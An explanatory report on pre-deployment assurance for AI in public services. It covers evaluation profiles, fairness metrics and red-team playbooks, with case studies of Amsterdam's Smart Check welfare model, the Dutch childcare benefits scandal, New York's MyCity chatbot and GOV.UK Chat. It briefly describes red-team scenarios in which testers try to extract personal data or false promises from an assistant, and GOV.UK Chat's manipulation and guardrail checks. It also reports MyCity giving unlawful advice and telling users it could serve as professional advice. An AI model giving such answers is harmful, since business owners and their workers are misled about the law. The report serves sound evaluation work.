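# Pre-deployment assurance for AI in public services: evaluation profiles, red-team playbooks and model cards

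## What an agency must know before it deploys AI, and the documents that record it

Pre-deployment assurance means gathering and checking evidence about an AI system before an organisation puts it to use. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term "assurance" to accountancy and describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. In a government agency, this work ends when a named official approves or refuses one particular use of AI.

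Suppose a welfare office wants to put an AI assistant on its website. Claimants would type in questions, such as whether they can keep their housing benefit if they take a part-time job, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more) would answer from the office's guidance. The supplier's demonstration went well, and an official now has to sign off on the assistant, knowing that a claimant who gets a wrong answer may turn down the job, or take it and end up in debt to the state. The official needs to know whether the assistant works for this task, for whom it fails, whether someone can make it fail, and who is responsible when it does.

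The first two questions belong in an evaluation profile, which states, for one use, what the agency measures, on which test cases, against which baseline and with which pass marks. The baseline is easy to forget, but staff on the telephone line make mistakes too. An assistant that gets 6% of answers wrong is less accurate than staff who get 3% wrong, but more accurate than staff who get 15% wrong. The agency must set the pass marks, or acceptance thresholds, before testing, since a team that has seen its results will be tempted to set them just below those results. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for British public bodies, therefore includes writing down target values in the planning phase, before anyone has collected data or trained a model.

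Test cases based on ordinary users can miss problems that unusual users would expose. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. A tester might pose as a claimant and try to get the assistant to reveal someone else's details, or press it to promise a payment that does not exist. The red-team playbook sets out the scope, testers, scenarios, severity scale and rules for this testing, along with the arrangements for reporting failures and retesting after a fix.

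A model card is a short, structured description of a model's intended uses, training, test results, limits and risks. A system card does the same for a whole product. The provider, the organisation that develops and supplies the AI, usually writes the model card. The agency that uses the AI is the deployer. The model card helps answer the first three questions, but only in general terms, because its writer probably didn't know about the welfare office.

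The official who answers for the assistant signs a page that names them, the use they approve and the risks that remain. By signing, the official accepts those risks. Before then, someone who did not build the system should have checked the evidence. TAIRC, a research group that studies how to evaluate and document AI, proposes a good test of whether the file is complete, which is that a qualified reviewer who never relied on the sales presentation should be able to reconstruct the decision from the written record. In *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, the group also argues that the agency should write the first document itself, setting out the exact task, the people it affects, the forbidden uses and the decisions that stay with officials. Otherwise the agency tests a product before deciding what it wants the product for.

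"Assurance profile" is a convenient label for the whole set of documents, but neither it nor "evaluation profile" is a standardised term, so an official who asks a supplier for one may not get what they expect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "profile" differently. In its *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), a use-case profile is a version of NIST's AI risk management framework adapted to one setting, such as hiring. An organisation can also write one profile of how it manages AI risk now and another of how it wants to, then work on closing the gap. NIST, which is now revising the framework, does not prescribe a template, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published its own. In CSET's *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*, the priority of each item depends on who is using the profile and at what stage.

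### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained program. The system a claimant uses consists of the model plus its instructions, the documents it draws on, its filters, and any tools it can operate. Suppose two welfare offices buy the same model. One instructs it to answer only from this year's guidance and to pass questions about individual cases to staff. The other gives it a folder that still contains last year's rates and connects it to claimants' files. The second office's assistant quotes wrong amounts and could leak personal data, and neither problem would appear in the model card.

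Several organisations can supply these layers. TAIRC points out that a reseller may add a filter, and an integrator may add a component that searches documents and feeds passages to the model, before the agency adds its own instructions. The British government's digital office, CDDO, therefore asks for two kinds of check. Its *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) uses "testing" for checks on the whole system, including its infrastructure and interfaces, and "evaluation" for checks on the model. Other writers use the two words more loosely, so it helps to ask a supplier which check it means.

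This is also why a vendor's benchmark score does not settle the agency's question. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The score may come from an earlier version of the model, and almost certainly comes from one tested without the office's instructions and documents. The tasks seldom resemble the questions people bring to the office, such as a misspelt one from somebody worried about the rent. A single score also combines failures with very different consequences. For a tool that summarises official documents, TAIRC would separately count unsupported claims, omitted provisions, wrong citations and cases where the tool treats superseded rules as current. A poor benchmark score may still be a good reason to stop early, but after a good score the agency still needs to test the tool.

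Testing by the agency or an outsider does not guarantee a sound evaluation either, because even an independent tester can choose unrepresentative questions or the wrong measure. Good results can also become outdated. If the provider replaces the model or the office changes the instructions, the old model card and scores may describe a system that is no longer in use. A change large enough to have this effect is a significant modification, and the office has to decide in advance which changes count as one.

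### Counting errors

Most of the numbers in an evaluation profile come from a table of counts, like the invented one below. In this example, a benefits office uses a program to flag applications for a fraud check, and staff have reviewed 1,000 applications by hand to establish which were inaccurate.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, not flagged | 722 | 152 | 874 |
| Accurate, flagged (false positives) | 38 | 38 | 76 |
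| Inaccurate, flagged | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Inaccurate, not flagged (false negatives) | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The error rate is the share of all cases that the program got wrong, which here is 76 plus 12 out of 1,000, or 8.8%. A supplier could advertise this as 91% accuracy. But a program that never flagged anyone would have made only 50 mistakes, an error rate of 5%, and caught nothing. The error rate on its own is therefore a poor guide when the cases being sought are rare.

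The false-positive rate is the share of accurate applications that the program flagged, here 76 of 950, or 8%. The false-negative rate is the share of inaccurate applications that it missed, here 12 of 50, or 24%. Of the 114 people flagged, 76, or two in three, had done nothing wrong. Neither rate gives this share, which an applicant under investigation would most like to know.

The selection rate, the share of people whom the program picks out rightly or wrongly, is 8.5% in group A and 23% in group B. Unequal selection rates do not prove unfairness, since one group's applications may contain more mistakes than another's. In this table, however, 5% of applications are inaccurate in both groups. The difference lies in the false-positive rate, which is 5% for group A and 20% for group B, and the overall rate of 8% hides it. The British framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe,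 fair and reliable AI*, calls for this breakdown and gives the example of a false-negative rate of 5% in one group and 9% in another. The team must try to narrow such a gap if it exceeds what they had agreed to accept. Rates for small groups need careful interpretation because a single case can change them substantially. Group B's false-negative rate is based on ten applications, and one more miss would have raised it from 20% to 30%.

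The same measures apply to the website assistant once the office has decided what counts as a positive. If a positive is "you are entitled to this benefit", a false negative occurs when the assistant tells an entitled person that she does not qualify. She never applies, so the office has no file on her and does not learn of the mistake. The office can find these errors only through test questions with known answers, not through complaints.

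Selection rates also show why an agency must measure the whole process and not only the model. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The profile included level of study, age and distance from the parental home, but not origin. Advalvas, the news site of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, reported that the algorithm was still twice as likely to label students with a non-European migration background "high risk", because they tend to live nearer their parents after moving out. Distance served as a proxy, a neutral-looking feature that tracks a protected one. Investigators then chose by hand whom to visit at home, and they selected students with a migration background 6.2 times as often as other students. An evaluation of the algorithm alone would have missed this larger disparity.

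### Testing, assessment, audit and certification

Suppliers' brochures often mention performance testing and impact assessment together, but the two serve different purposes. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* defines performance testing as comparing a system with numerical requirements set in advance. An impact assessment sets out whom a use of AI could affect, how badly, and what the agency will do about it, and it can begin before there is anything to test. For an assistant that answers claimants' questions, testing would measure how often the answers are wrong. The impact assessment would cover what happens to a claimant who relies on a wrong answer, and whether the office will compensate them for the loss.

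An audit checks a system, or the organisation running it, against a standard. A compliance audit checks against laws and internal policies. A bias audit examines the system's inputs and outputs. In one form, which RTAU's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) traces to research on discrimination, the auditor submits two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name. An auditor could test the assistant in a similar way by asking the same question in fluent English and in broken English.

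Certification means that an independent body attests that a product, organisation or person has met objective standards. It therefore depends on having standards, and few exist for AI. ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector*, a compliance vendor's article, reports that the British government has acknowledged the shortage. The government had already said that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A supplier's information security certificate may be genuine, but it does not show whether its AI system answers questions about housing benefit correctly.

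None of these exercises blocks deployment by itself. That takes a binding pass mark or an official who declines to sign. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research body, argued for using assessment, assurance and audit together, observing that identifying and assessing risks does not ensure that anyone avoids them. An agency can correctly predict a harm in its impact assessment and still deploy the system.

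### Why public services are a special case

A claimant has only one welfare office, unlike a customer who can go to another shop if they dislike its chatbot. The office must also act within the law and give reasons that the claimant can contest. If a program applies a rule wrongly, it repeats the error in every file in the country, while a clerk who misreads the rule harms only the people that clerk serves.

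The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a self-learning program that scored applications and renewals for the risk of inaccuracy. The tax office, which runs the benefits scheme, adopted this "risk classification model" in 2013. The scheme reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax office pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so the poorest parents have the most to repay if something goes wrong. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (2021) reports that income was one of about 20 criteria in the model. The tax office defended its use by pointing to a statistical link between income and wrongful applications. Another criterion was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received a higher risk score.

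Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes what happened after a high score. The tax office suspended the payments at once and passed the file to a civil servant, who could not see what had produced the score. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no reply. If a childcare contract lacked a signature, the office could reclaim everything it had paid, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If someone labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the office added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without any verification, and the person lost the right to repay in instalments. Families went into debt, and some lost their homes.

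The tax office had not assessed the risks to human rights before it started. It measured success by whether fraud detection brought in enough money to cover its own costs. Money taken from a parent who had made no mistake counted towards that target as much as money taken from a fraudster. A false-positive rate would have counted such cases as errors, and a selection rate by nationality would have revealed the citizenship criterion early. When the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later reviewed all the applications from 2014 and 2018, it found that parents of foreign descent had been up to twice as likely to be selected for supervisory action, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). That comparison covers all of the tax office's supervision, so it does not show how much of the disparity came from the model.

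Parliament's harsh rules and officials' rigid reading of them also contributed to the harm, and Amnesty International does not blame the model alone. Even a model with no false positives would still have sent parents with a missing signature into the same recovery procedure. An impact assessment might have caught this, because it examines what happens to people after they are scored. It is less certain that anyone would have acted on the finding. Four government advisory councils warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, but those responsible took years to acknowledge the scale of the damage.

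The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the cabinet in January 2021. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its handling of applicants' dual-nationality data, which the authority called "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper". A separate decision in April 2022 concerned a fraud blacklist. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) lists among the breaches the tax office's failure to properly involve its own data protection officer in the impact assessment.

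How many people the scandal harmed is still in dispute. The state has compensated 44,000 parents. NL Times (2026) reports, in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal*, that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to seven sources of the newspaper NRC. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said nobody could know without reassessing every file. The state's liability is still growing. In December 2026, three members of parliament questioned the government about a ruling by a court in The Hague that the state is liable for harm to an affected parent's children (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

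Some in the Netherlands have concluded that better evidence is the wrong remedy for this kind of system. The state commission against discrimination and racism, which the government set up after the scandal, advised in its final report that public bodies stop data-driven profiling. According to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026), the commission reasoned that filtering citizens by postcode, education or income can introduce a forbidden distinction without anyone noticing. NL Times' *State commission* (2026) reported that the commission also found the government had not sufficiently carried out its recommendations.

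## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, stopped after testing

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam tried to build a fair version of the kind of profiling system that the state commission now advises against. The model, called Smart Check, flagged welfare applications that seemed to need investigation. The city tested it for bias, corrected it, piloted it on real applicants and then abandoned it.

The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code when they asked. It could not legally share applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the story Lighthouse wrote from that analysis with MIT Technology Review and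 a Dutch newspaper.

### The existing process

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation may delay the applicant's money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. Bodaar said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

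Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first step, choosing which applications to pass on. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find real problems in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) presents preventing debt as the main aim. People who receive too much welfare have to repay the excess, so catching an error at the application stage may keep them out of debt.

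The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which gave it a human baseline to compare with the model. Agencies rarely do this before they deploy a model. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

### The model and its training data

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. A score above 0.56 meant a referral. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the features, so that staff could see what raised a particular score.

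The training data gave reasons to doubt the model's scores, even though they could be explained. The model learned from city staff's conclusions in earlier cases, and the city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city consulted, warned about historic bias in such data. If caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could wrongly learn to predict more fraud in that group. The mix of training cases was also unrepresentative, with more than half labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

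### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city then had to decide what counted as treating groups equally. Lighthouse Reports compares four measures and gives the first model's results on each.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False-positive share | What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
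| False-positive rate | Of those who needed no investigation, what share did it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, what share needed no investigation? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch applicants under the model on every measure except the false discovery rate, where Dutch applicants fared worse. Someone who wanted to defend or attack the model could therefore have chosen a measure that supported their case.

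Amsterdam chose to equalise the false-positive share because officials were concerned about how needless investigations affect people and wanted each group to bear the same burden of them. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions. Because the city had already chosen its measure, it could not respond to the first results by switching to the false discovery rate and announcing that the model favoured migrants.

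But the choice had a drawback, which an invented example illustrates. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 100 applications in group A and 400 in group B need investigation. The program finds 80% of these in each group. The middle column shows the results for group B if both groups have the same false-positive share, and the right-hand column shows them if both have the same false-positive rate.

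| | Group A | Group B, equal shares | Group B, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 320 | 320 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| False-positive share | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 53% | 22% | 16% |
| Selection rate | 17% | 41% | 38% |

With equal shares, the program wrongly flags 90 people in each group. But group B has only 600 people who need no investigation, against 900 in group A, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged. Cutting group B's wrong flags to 60 removes that difference but widens the gap in the false discovery rate. Raising group B's false discovery rate to group A's 53%, with the same correct flags, would mean wrongly flagging 360 people in group B, or 60% of those who need no investigation.

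The conflict comes from a simple ratio. In any group, the number of wrong flags for each correct one equals

(false-positive rate × share needing no investigation) ÷ (detection rate × share needing investigation).

If two groups have the same false-positive rate and the same detection rate but different shares needing investigation, the ratio and the false discovery rate must also differ, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly. A more accurate program can still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

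The published percentages imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in Amsterdam's data counted as needing investigation. So even with equal false-positive shares, a non-Dutch applicant whose application did not need investigation would have had about a 30% higher risk of being wrongly flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position. These calculations assume that the labels are correct. If past caseworkers had judged non-Dutch applicants too harshly, some of the difference between 47% and 60% would be due to bias, and none of the four measures would reveal it.

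### Correcting the first version

The city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists then re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Its errors were skewed in the opposite direction from the caseworkers', and Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more biased overall against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

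The team knew that the project would end if it could not correct this. It tried reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, the team gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for cases that had not merited investigation. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and meriting investigation that the model could pick up through its other features.

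Reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false-positive share, the measure the city had chosen, and in internal testing the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as expected from the ratio above. The model had also been wrongly flagging full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened after reweighting. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

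Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also worried that there are too many subgroups for anyone to test them all. A model that treats migrants fairly on average may still treat migrant women unfairly, and if someone fixes that, it may still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes.

By spring 2023 the city's data protection officer, Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. The city also published an entry, *Researchworthiness*, in the public Algorithm Register. There it told residents that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it could judge which applications needed investigation better than a staff member could. At that point, the evidence for both claims came from old applications.

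### The pilot

The pilot began in spring or summer 2023 (the city and the journalists give different dates), ran for a few months and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. This time a wrong flag could lead to an investigation. An employee was supposed to check each flagged application first, and the city trained staff not to trust the model too readily.

According to the journalists, the model failed on both of the city's main aims. It flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and it was hardly better at identifying applications that warranted investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants.

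The unrealistic mix of training cases is part of the explanation. A model trained on data in which half of the applications are suspect will score ordinary applicants too high, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold of 0.56. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the team had not tried to correct for gender, and that bias reversed too.

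On its project page, the City of Amsterdam reports instead that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance deserves more weight because they published the underlying counts, although the city had trouble reproducing some of its own earlier results. The city may be right to call the bias analysis "inconclusive". At the caseworkers' rate of about 7%, 1,600 applications would yield only about 110 flags. The model flagged a larger share, but unless it flagged many times more people, the difference between women and men involved a small number of cases.

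The pilot's design made the disagreement harder to settle. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old selection process, which left the city with no comparison over the same months. The city had measured a human baseline earlier but lost it in the pilot, where it mattered most. It could have kept one by sending a random share of applications to caseworkers as before.

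Even so, the pilot revealed problems that the tests on old applications had missed, and did so before the city had committed to the model. Few agencies have comparable evidence. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds there is still little evidence of how public-sector AI behaves inside the organisations that use it.

### The decision to stop

De Zwart advised the city in early November 2023 to end the project. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. The decision lay with Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, who would have to answer for the model in public, rather than with the team that had spent years on it. Later that month he told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot."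 He afterwards explained that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias.

The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That is less than a quarter of what it had hoped to save in one year, so a different alderman could have made a financial case for continuing.

The City of Amsterdam says that Groot Wassink stopped the model because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination "with certainty". No pilot of any size could have met that standard, because a sample can only limit how large a gap between groups might be. To set a usable acceptance threshold, the city would have had to state the largest gap it would accept and how sure it had to be that the true gap was smaller.

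The applications went back to the caseworkers, who would have failed the same standard. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this was also "a decision to go back to the analog process", with the biases that the city had just measured. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, then postponed it several times. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink proposed another pilot, which would add random checks to those that staff make on suspicion. Random checks would show how often each group's applications actually contain errors, which the city can't learn from the caseworkers' files or from a model trained on them.

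### The objection that testing could not answer

Well before the pilot, the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, had told the city to stop. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and after further meetings the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that running every applicant's personal data through a model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control.

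Officials took this partly as advice on design. They dropped age and other variables that might introduce bias, and cut the number of features. On proportionality, they argued in the Algorithm Register that better selection would mean fewer needless investigations, which would benefit applicants. De Koning doubted that anything would have persuaded the council, and said there was "too much emotion" in the group after the earlier scandals.

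The officials' answer on proportionality was good if the model worked, since an applicant might well prefer a program that reads 15 facts about them to an investigator at the door. But the answer depended on a prediction that, by the journalists' figures, the pilot proved wrong. The council's argument about rights did not depend on the results in the same way. When members heard that the caseworkers were biased too, they did not count this in the model's favour. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living and the distrust that recipients faced.

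Dutch law gives this kind of objection some force. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court found the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy. A low error rate might count in a system's favour when a court weighs the two, but it cannot decide the case alone. Safeguards do not necessarily persuade the people concerned, either. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a study of benefit recipients found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

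De Zwart thought that the city had applied every responsible-AI tool to "fundamentally a bad idea". He asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had never applied. Elected politicians are the obvious people to decide what the city wants a model for. But the city council first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Its detailed session on how the model worked took place a year later, after the alderman had stopped Smart Check.

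## Two government chatbots: New York's MyCity and Britain's GOV.UK Chat

Amsterdam could count its model's mistakes because the model either flagged an application or did not. A chatbot's answers are harder to assess, because an answer may be true but leave out a condition that matters to the person asking, or may accurately summarise an outdated page. New York City and the British government have each offered the public a chatbot that answers from official web pages, and both chatbots have given wrong answers about the law. The British government published an error rate before it released its chatbot, whereas New Yorkers learned of their chatbot's errors from journalists.

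### MyCity

Mayor Eric Adams announced New York's chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages.

In March 2024, The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, published the chatbot's answers to questions a small business owner might ask. The chatbot answered that a boss could take a cut of workers' tips, which is illegal, and cited the city's information on payroll and tips. It also answered that landlords did not have to accept tenants on rental assistance. The business news site Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's own website, discriminating by lawful source of income has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.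 Another answer was that businesses could refuse cash, despite a 2020 city law. Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* mentions a further wrong answer, on whether businesses have to tell staff about schedule changes.

Much of the harm from such answers would fall on people who had never used the chatbot. If a restaurant owner followed the advice on tips, the waiters would lose money.

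The Markup chose its own questions, so its results do not show what share of all answers were wrong. An official deciding whether to launch would hardly need that figure, because one answer telling employers they may take workers' tips is reason enough to wait.

The answers were also inconsistent. When Quartz asked the question about rental assistance, the chatbot answered correctly that landlords must accept such tenants. When a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if the landlord failed to make repairs, it answered with an unqualified no. The Markup then asked the identical question twice, and both answers differed sharply from the lawyer's, possibly because the city was changing the system at the time.

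Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that had also made mistakes in its early days and then improved. TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* quotes a city spokesperson who defended the tool by pointing to its "beta" label and its disclaimers. The page had already warned of occasional "incorrect, harmful or biased content", and the city added more prominent warnings to double-check the answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot if it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

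Officials had known this kind of failure was possible. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit, and said, "That can't happen to government." A partner at the company that worked on the tool with Kim's office recalled that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?"

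A simple test before launch would have caught the errors. The city's lawyers could have listed a few dozen legal duties that businesses often get wrong, written a question and correct answer for each, and put every question to the chatbot several times in different words. The city would then have blocked the launch if any answer recommended breaking the law. The rules on cash and rental assistance were obvious choices for the list, since both had been in force for years. Repeating each question matters because the chatbot's answers were inconsistent. A chatbot that gets a question wrong half the time has a 50% chance of passing if asked once, but only about a 3% chance of passing five independent attempts.

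The city later improved some answers, seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and made visitors accept its limitations before using it. In January 2026 a budget gap drew the attention of a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, to the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000. By 4 February the city had taken it down, almost two years after learning of the errors.

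The city has been slow to improve its wider management of AI. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reports that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how it should use AI. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the city also proposed a rule in October 2026 that would require businesses' customer service chatbots to avoid giving incorrect information and to let customers reach a person.

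### How GOV.UK Chat produces an answer

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, GOV.UK, built its first chatbot prototype in July 2023. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains the chatbot's method, retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant passages to a language model, which uses them to write the answer.

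The software first leaves out pages likely to contain personal data. It splits the rest at their headings into short sections and converts each section into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In October 2025 there were roughly 700,000 sections from about 100,000 pages, according to the chatbot's public transparency record, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*.

The software rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. A language model checks whether the user is trying to manipulate the system and sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or something that guidance can answer. If guidance can answer it, the software finds the sections closest to it in meaning and moves current, authoritative pages up the list. The model then writes an answer, with instructions to use only those sections and to cite them. If they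 cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer. As *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* explains, a further call to a language model then checks the draft against rules that exclude personal data and political rhetoric, among other things. The user sees the answer with links to the source pages.

An answer can go wrong at several of these steps. The search may miss the right page, the model may misread it, or the page may not exist. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the chatbot does not draw on the detailed manuals of HMRC, the tax authority. GDS's public testing tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, runs test questions through one component at a time and compares the results with expected ones, which helps engineers find the faulty step. An agency approving the service also needs to mark the complete answers users will see.

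### The pilots

GDS gave the public access in stages. Its *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) recounts that in 2023 it tested the chatbot internally in three phases, then with a dozen users, and then invited 1,000 people. In November 2024 it began a larger pilot for people running businesses, with links on selected pages of the website. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that the links were on 30 pages and the pilot had up to 15,000 places. In 2025 GDS gave a test version of its phone app to a smaller group for four weeks. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of the two later pilots.

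| | Invited users, 2023 | Business pages, from November 2024 | Phone app, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 invited | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | No figure given | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | A sample | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses | 157 | 576 | 45 |
| Found it useful | Nearly 70% | No figure given | 73% |
| Satisfied | Just under 65% | No figure given | 64% |

Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. GDS attributes the improvement to its data scientists and better underlying models. The first pilot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the second used GPT-4o, and the version in the app uses Anthropic's Claude.

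Users in the first pilot liked the chatbot, but experts who checked a sample of its answers found them less accurate than GOV.UK requires. In a few cases it had presented invented information as fact. GDS delayed the release and kept access restricted while it changed how the software splits and searches pages. In the second pilot, the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because the user had phrased the question unclearly. GDS made it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

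GDS also accepted slower answers, averaging 10.7 seconds, for the sake of accuracy. Users liked a version that displayed the text as the model wrote it, but the software has to check each answer before anyone reads it. GDS would have to redesign those checks before it could display answers that way.

On 26 March 2026 GDS made the chatbot available to everyone with the app, without announcing it, and watched how people used it. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May, and that the chatbot performed as well as in the last pilot. At the pilot's rates, about 1,300 answers would have been inaccurate in those seven weeks if all the questions were within scope. The app had 563,000 registered users by then, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall,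 2026), so the number of inaccurate answers could grow quickly. In August GDS was still calling the chatbot experimental, and it had planned to start testing ways to bring it to the whole website later in the year.

In these posts, GDS never mentions setting a pass mark in advance. It writes that the results gave it the confidence to widen access, but does not say whether 85% would have been enough. The baseline is also incomplete. GDS reports that the chatbot scored higher than widely used consumer AI assistants on questions about government, and that users found it faster and easier than browsing the website and comparable to searching it. An agency would also want to know how often its telephone helpline staff give wrong answers, because GDS hopes the chatbot will replace some of those calls.

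### Why satisfaction cannot stand in for accuracy

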